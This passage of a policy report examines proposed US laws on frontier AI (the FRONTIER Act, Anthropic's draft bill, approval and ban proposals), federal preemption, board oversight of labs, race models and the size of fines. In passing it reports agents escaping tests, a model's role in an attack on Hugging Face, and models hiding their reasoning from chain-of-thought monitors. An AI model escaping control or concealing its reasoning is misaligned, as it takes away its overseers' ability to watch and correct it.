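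The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using long-standing consumer law to investigate AI labs. CBS News reported that in October 2026 the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The law covers unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC can examine whether a lab misled customers about its safeguards, but the law does not let it decide whether a new model may go on sale. The inquiry may still help directors, because executives who have to testify about an incident will find it harder to keep the same facts from the board.

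### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far. The bill grew out of a longer draft that the two published in June. That draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, a basis in law and up to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

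The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but its auditors could also question staff. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a lab could no longer write all its own safety rules.

The largest developers, those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department. An auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while a verifier would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the department at the same time, so managers could not soften the findings first. The company would have 14 days to reply with the corrections it plans to make, and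 the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether they are adequate.

A board choosing between a costly delay and releasing a model that might be unsafe would therefore have a written outside opinion on the safeguards. The bill does not mention directors, so managers could respond to the verifier without consulting them. But the company would have to publish a summary of each report, and directors who knew that a licensed verifier had found the safeguards inadequate would struggle to argue in a Delaware court that they had not been warned.

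Verifiers would accept a model's safeguards if its "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This standard is looser than it sounds, because the bill does not define whose benefits count. A lab that expects its next model to cure diseases could argue for accepting more danger than a lab with a modest product. The estimates of those benefits would come largely from the people who want to release the model.

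Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But each company would choose its own verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The largest developers would have a year to comply after the department licensed the first verifier able to accept them as clients, so the system would start slowly.

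Companies would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as a critical incident even if nobody were hurt, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Companies could face penalties of $1 million for each day they breached the reporting or audit rules, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether penalties accrue daily.

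### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A preliminary order could be based on an initial judgment and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Courts could review a final order, but they could review a preliminary order only on constitutional claims.

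Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone might not deter a company of that size. The criminal penalty is more serious, because anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. This might include directors who voted to ignore the order. Insurers paid the whole of the Boeing directors' settlement, but insurance could not protect directors from a prison sentence.

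Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's wording may already allow some earlier action. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, these definitions don't require the mass harm itself to be close. A Secretary who expected a lawsuit would probably still wait for stronger evidence.

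Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on in October 2026, would let a judge decide whether to suspend a model. Outside evaluators would assess each lab periodically. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

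Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and the harm would have to meet the threshold in California's SB 53 (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes, such as extortion, that a model commits without human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

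Under Anthropic's plan, a board that wanted to release a model whose safety was in doubt would have more time, because the government would have to build a case before anyone could stop the release. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but a judge with no technical staff would depend on what the two sides presented. If the lab had stronger evidence simply because it had spent months with the model, the release would probably go ahead.

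There is still a good argument for involving a judge. The Secretary of Commerce serves the president, and the Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in February. A president can also pressure boards directly. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026 during a national security scandal, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the directors said five days later that they did not intend to bring him back, but they brought him back by 23 November after President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them. The dispute wasn't about AI safety, but the president got the board to reverse its decision without having any legal power over it.

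The FRONTIER Act deals with political misuse differently, by requiring written findings, a hearing and notice to Congress. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule. Officials could presumably still restrict a model on other grounds, such as keeping it from foreign rivals.

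### Approval before release

The government has to show that a model is dangerous to use emergency powers over it. Other proposals would keep a model off the market until its developer satisfies an official that it is safe.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused would face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* explains that developers could not deploy a model until they had shown that they complied with the programme.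 Complying may mean only submitting to the tests, so a model could perform badly on them and still reach customers.

Supporters of approval argue that companies have rushed unsafe products to market and that the public cannot rely on the companies' own testing. A rule that binds every lab would also help a cautious director, because managers could no longer argue that a delay would hand customers to a less careful American rival. But approval before release comes too late for a danger that appears in testing, as one did at OpenAI in July. A regulator can also approve something unsafe, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

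### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

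During the pause, a board would have no costly decision to make about new models. It would have to ensure that managers obeyed the pause, and the duty of oversight would apply fully because the danger would no longer be a business risk. Investors and staff would have much less reason to blame the directors for stopping, since every American competitor would have to stop too.

How much the ban would disrupt depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces an announcement with a narrower definition, which covers systems that exceed humans across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Brockman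 says Astra already meets OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is being generally smarter than humans. If he is right, even a ban with the narrower definition might outlaw a model that businesses already use.

Several employees of leading labs support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The strongest objection is that an American ban would not bind other countries. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause in the United States would take effect even if other countries had not joined.

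| Proposal | Who could stop a model | At what stage | What it would take | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or release | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use | Proof of an imminent risk of mass harm from one of three causes | Unconfirmed |
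| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before release | A developer that has not shown compliance with the testing programme | Daily fines |
| Sanders-Casar bill | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development and release | No finding during the pause; afterwards, a refusal of approval | Dissolution; 20 years in prison |

### Markets, liability and small firms

Some supporters of regulation distrust both fixed rules and bans. Fathom argues that AI changes faster than any law can, so the government should license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods. In an interview for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already support outside audits. Verification gives a board more evidence, but the board still makes the decision unless the danger becomes an emergency.

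Liability would also leave the decision with the board but make the company pay for harm. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules alongside incident reports and a government power to halt dangerous models. Directors could then weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of a delay. This works best for harms the company could afford. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability gives directors too little reason to avoid the largest disasters, which are the ones these bills are about.

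Others fear that regulation will protect the biggest companies from competition. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The concern is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone. It is less convincing against the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits only for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and verifiers only for those that have spent at least $10 billion. A newcomer that has spent that much can afford an auditor. Requiring approval before release could do more to entrench the leading labs, because a young company with one model would earn nothing while it waited.

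The bill's text gives some support to the opposite worry, that a law will fix a weak standard in place. The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient methods let a small company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Would federal law replace the states' rules?

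Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the most disputed part of these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration then tried to override state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that existing federal rules already override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

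The administration has had more success with persuasion. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

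The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Labs would mostly exchange state rules on audits and incident reports for stricter federal ones. California's rule that directors receive employees' warnings every quarter would probably survive, because it concerns communication inside a company. That matters because the July text has no whistleblower rules. States could still use general laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI.

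Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas but would protect whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The company therefore has to show that its draft is strong enough to justify the override. Anthropic later conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web.

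Critics fear that states will lose the ability to respond to new dangers. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers opposed the June draft's three-year freeze, and he told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". State laws have already shaped the federal bill, whose audit rules closely follow those of Illinois. If Congress had blocked such laws in 2025, it would have had fewer state rules to draw on for the bill.

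Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. A state could then, for example, require auditors to report to a lab's directors. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and companies might still face several sets of rules. The new version would also add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

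Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill from January. Trump, who has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", could veto it. Overriding a veto would take about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### An insider asks for rules

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for outside rules three days after Astra's release. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of improving AI. Researchers still cannot predict how a model will apply what it has learned to situations unlike its training, so they depend on watching what it does.

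That is becoming harder too. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, which Pachocki said is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down.

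Pachocki therefore wants the labs' voluntary frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars" that a lab must meet before it continues development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until such rules exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks the best argument for moving quickly is the need for AI that can defend against other AI, but he does not think this need excuses recklessness.

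The essay's proposal goes further than any of the bills except Sanders and Casar's, because it would make continued development conditional on safety. It is less clear how anyone would check that a lab had met that condition. If the best method of monitoring is failing, a dangerous model may be able to pass every test an auditor has. The FRONTIER Act leaves this problem to the verifiers, who would have to propose their own methods when they applied for a licence.

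Pachocki also directs research toward the self-improving systems he worries about, because he believes that OpenAI cannot otherwise stay at the frontier. One would expect this from someone who thinks that stopping alone achieves little, though critics can call it hypocrisy. Paul Christiano gave a similar reason for wanting international coordination. OpenAI's directors now have a public warning from their own chief scientist, and even without a new law they can ask him how many months he means by "much longer".

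### Labs as lawmakers

The companies that these laws would bind are also helping to write them. OpenAI has sent proposals to California's governor, and Anthropic has sent a complete bill to Congress. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that technology trade groups backed the June draft, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen attacked its preemption clause. CCIA promotes its own estimate that overriding state AI laws would be worth $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption.

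Legislators need some of this help, since few of them understand the technology as well as Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI. The labs also know which safeguards are practical. But the labs may support rules they already follow and leave out the ones that would force them to make a hard choice.

Comparing Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act gives some idea of how far this has happened. Where the two differ on stopping a model, Anthropic's version is usually easier on the labs. It covers fewer kinds of danger, doesn't require evaluators to be licensed, and makes the government persuade a judge. Its whistleblower protections, however, are stricter on labs than the Act's. The draft would also give the government a formal way to stop Anthropic's own models, which no company seeking only to avoid regulation would propose. But after the suspension in June, Anthropic had good reason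 to prefer a power that requires a high threshold and a judge's approval over one that officials could use without either.

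## What the cases share and where they differ

Measured by the four steps of oversight, boards have fallen short at different points.

| Board | Did directors notice? | Could they judge? | Could they act? | Did their power survive its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Partly; they distrusted Altman but missed important facts | Poorly; they relied on a second-hand memo | Yes | No; they gave way within five days |
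| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Probably not before 19 July | Uncertain; the committee had one AI researcher | Yes for releases, unclear for training | Untested in a serious dispute |
| Anthropic | Not before the company scanned its test records | Uncertain; neither known member of the safety committee is an AI researcher | Only with a majority, which the trust's directors have sometimes lacked | Untested; founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
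| Meta | Unconfirmed for AI | Doubtful; no independent director works as an AI researcher | Yes, legally | Unlikely; Zuckerberg could replace them |
| SpaceX | No public record | No public record | Apparently not against Musk | Unlikely; Musk could replace them |
| Alphabet | No public record | No public record | Yes, legally | Only if the founders allow it |
| Boeing before the crashes | No, according to shareholders | Hardly tested, because employees' concerns did not reach them | Yes | Untested |
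| Boeing after the crashes | Mostly | Better than before | Yes, but the FAA imposed the costliest limits | No known challenge |

Most of these boards had enough legal power to act, and a lack of information was the more common problem. But the evidence is very uneven. OpenAI's first board looks worst partly because its members had to testify under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Nobody has questioned the directors of SpaceX or Alphabet in that way, so the blank entries for those boards are not evidence of better oversight.

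The last column is mostly guesswork, because only OpenAI's first board is known to have used its power in open conflict with its chief executive. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring does little to prevent another such crisis, since the Foundation's directors still don't answer to investors. They consider a crisis much less likely at Anthropic, whose stockholders can end the trust. But their concern is directors who intervene too much. If the directors were right about a danger, OpenAI's would be in a stronger legal position than Anthropic's.

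Existing and proposed laws supply some of the missing steps:

- California's SB 53 helps directors notice problems, because they receive employees' warnings every quarter.
- New York's RAISE Act mainly informs the state and helps directors only indirectly.
- The Illinois law adds an annual audit from 2028, which should help directors both notice and judge.
- The European code of practice also helps with both, by asking for someone to oversee the risks and someone to report on whether the company's process works.
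- Delaware's duty of oversight gives directors a reason to look for problems and to respond to clear warnings.
- OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, which are not legislation, secure its committee's power to halt a release.
- The FRONTIER Act would give directors a licensed verifier's opinion and let the Secretary of Commerce act if they did not.

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also made a promise about boards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord's provisions for boards go further than those in any of the three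 state laws. They could matter most at SpaceX and Alphabet, where it is unconfirmed whether any committee oversees AI safety. But the accord is voluntary, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors.

Nothing on this list protects a director from dismissal. But if a law made rivals wait too, investors and staff would have less reason to turn against a cautious board.

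### An illustrative example with two labs

Suppose labs A and B each have a model that may be dangerous, and each must decide whether to release it now or wait. The numbers, which are invented, measure how well each lab does, with A's result first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | −7, 11 |
| **A releases** | 11, −7 | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 11 by releasing. If B releases, A gets −7 by waiting and 0 by releasing. Releasing is better by 7 in both cases, so A releases regardless of what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both release and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

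A penalty on releasing changes the decision only if it exceeds 7. With a penalty of 6, A would still get 5 by releasing rather than 4 by waiting if B waited, and −6 rather than −7 if B released. Both labs would therefore release and incur the penalty. The labs would also account for the chance of escaping punishment, so if they expected to incur the penalty half the time, it would have to exceed 14. If a large enough penalty applied only to A, A would wait, B would release, and A would get −7. American labs fear this outcome from a law that doesn't bind Chinese labs.

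The table leaves out harm to the public. OpenAI's directors are supposed to consider that harm, and they must ignore profit on safety questions. Their decision may depend on how much harm their release would add to the harm B causes anyway. A director who thinks it would add very little can vote for release without caring about money.

### When do labs race?

The example assumes that releasing is always worthwhile, whereas researchers have published models to work out when it is. In an early model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning, and its rivals respond by cutting safety too.

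The risk of a shared disaster can change this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, even a selfish firm has reason not to. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

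In the two-lab example, this middle case would arise if the danger of a shared disaster cut the reward for releasing alone from 11 to 3. A would then wait if it expected B to wait, because the reward when both wait is 4, but it would still release if it expected B to release. A penalty might be unnecessary, but each lab would need good evidence of what the other was doing.

Secrecy makes such restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, each has more to gain from pressing ahead, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. SB 53 does little about this, because rivals cannot see the confidential summaries that labs send California about their internal models.

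### Does a careful lab only yield ground?

Anthropic used this objection in February 2026 to justify dropping its promise to pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a rough way to measure how far the objection is true. In its model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab would ruin all three. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but it gets the full benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of commercial leadership.

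The racing labs put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best pace for the labs as a group would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. One lab slowing alone thus achieves 27% of what the common rule would.

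Most of this reduction doesn't depend on the rivals. If they had not slowed at all, the chance of catastrophe in the model would still have fallen to about 61%, because each lab contributes a third of the danger. One lab's caution achieves less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends only on the most capable firm. A lab in second place would achieve nothing by stopping while the leader carried on, but the leader could reduce the danger by pausing until its rival caught up.

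The better assumption depends on the danger. Agents have escaped from tests at several labs, so it helps if even one lab stops taking that risk. But if criminals need the most capable model for a new kind of attack, only restraint by the lab with that model helps. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that it must lead in technology to lead on safety, but only if Anthropic would use its lead to pause.

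Gan's percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk were 25%, the common rule would cut it to about 4%. Rivals might also speed up in response to a small slowdown if commercial leadership is worth little compared with the rest of their business. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that existing race models largely assume that the winner takes everything. Gan's model is milder, since a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55%.

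Gan also applied the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the accord's audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the labs would respond by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. That is a large benefit for an audit, but if the labs also kept to a common pace, the chance would fall to about 4%.

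There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player one step forward. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The experiment set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

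Players chose unsafe development about as often at 60% as at 90%. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. The analysis of opponents and race position was not planned in advance, and the players faced no shared disaster. Still, the results suggest that a heavier penalty may do less to slow a lab than seeing its rivals slow down.

### Eight minutes of revenue

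In the two-lab example, a penalty had to exceed 7, and real fines are probably far below the equivalent. Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic’s revenue rises 45% in the third quarter to $16.8bn* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that an amended filing put the figure at $16.96 billion. Either figure amounts to more than $180 million a day, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

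That is the maximum for each violation in California. It is also the maximum for a first violation in New York, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), and in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The European maximum of 3% of turnover is much higher, but the European Commission's *Article 101* bases it on "the preceding financial year". If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2026, the maximum would be about $138 million, because Anthropic's revenue in 2025, its last full financial year, was almost $4.6 billion. Anthropic took in $35 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, as thezvi notes. Using that figure instead would overstate the maximum as $1.05 billion, or nearly six days of Anthropic's revenue.

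| Maximum fine | Amount | Anthropic's revenue for |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), defying an order | $10 million a day | 78 minutes of each day |
| European Union, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| European Union, based on a $35 billion year | $1.05 billion | 5.7 days |

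The maximum fine for a fast-growing company is therefore sized for the much smaller company it used to be. Anthropic's maximum will rise in 2027. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and its maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

Whether a fine would sway a board depends on how it compares with the cost of waiting. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning the public about its cyber capabilities. If a delay of that length cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue, or about $500 million, a state would have to prove some 500 separate violations at $1 million each for the fines to match the loss. The $138 million European fine would also be too small, while the $1.05 billion one would be enough if Anthropic expected to pay it. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million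 in the third quarter, but its cash reserves are many times that.

Legislators had considered larger fines. SB 53's maximum was originally $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times the present limit, and the maximum would have risen as training costs grew.

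### What fines leave out

An order to stop can cost a lab far more than a fine. If a regulator withdrew a model that brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $37 million a day and more than $138 million within four days. Legislators also don't have to guess the right penalty, because an order removes the option to release. But if the order binds only one of two rivals, that lab still gets the −7.

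The European Commission can request that a model be withdrawn, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. New York removed a weaker power from its act. The earlier text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as a fine, but the amended section provides only for fines.

Lawsuits under other laws may cost developers more than any of these fines. New York's act gives injured people no new right to sue and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but injured people can still sue under other laws. California's SB 53 expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Meta's settlement with 47 states could reach $17.1 billion, slightly more than Anthropic earned in the third quarter,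 though it came only after years of alleged harm.

Customers can punish a lab faster than a court can. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that skips safety precautions may be found out, and nobody then uses its product. If discovery reduced the reward for releasing alone from 11 to 0 in the two-lab example, a lab that expected its rival to wait would also wait only if the chance of discovery was above 64%. Real customers seem more forgiving. Even after the Hugging Face attack, some business customers preferred Astra to several of Anthropic's models. They may have trusted the new safeguards or simply wanted the better product.

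Fines also fall on the company rather than on the directors who cast the votes. Each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, or roughly 1.3% of a company that some investors valued at $1.5 trillion. A founder's share of a $1 million fine would be about $13,000. Directors rarely pay damages themselves either. In Boeing's case, insurers funded the settlement.

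The prison sentences in the FRONTIER Act would apply only once the government had issued an order, so they would not make directors look for problems before then. Broader criminal liability might, but it could also drive away the people safety committees most need. A part-time director with no shares has little to gain from the job and would be risking prison over evidence that managers had selected.
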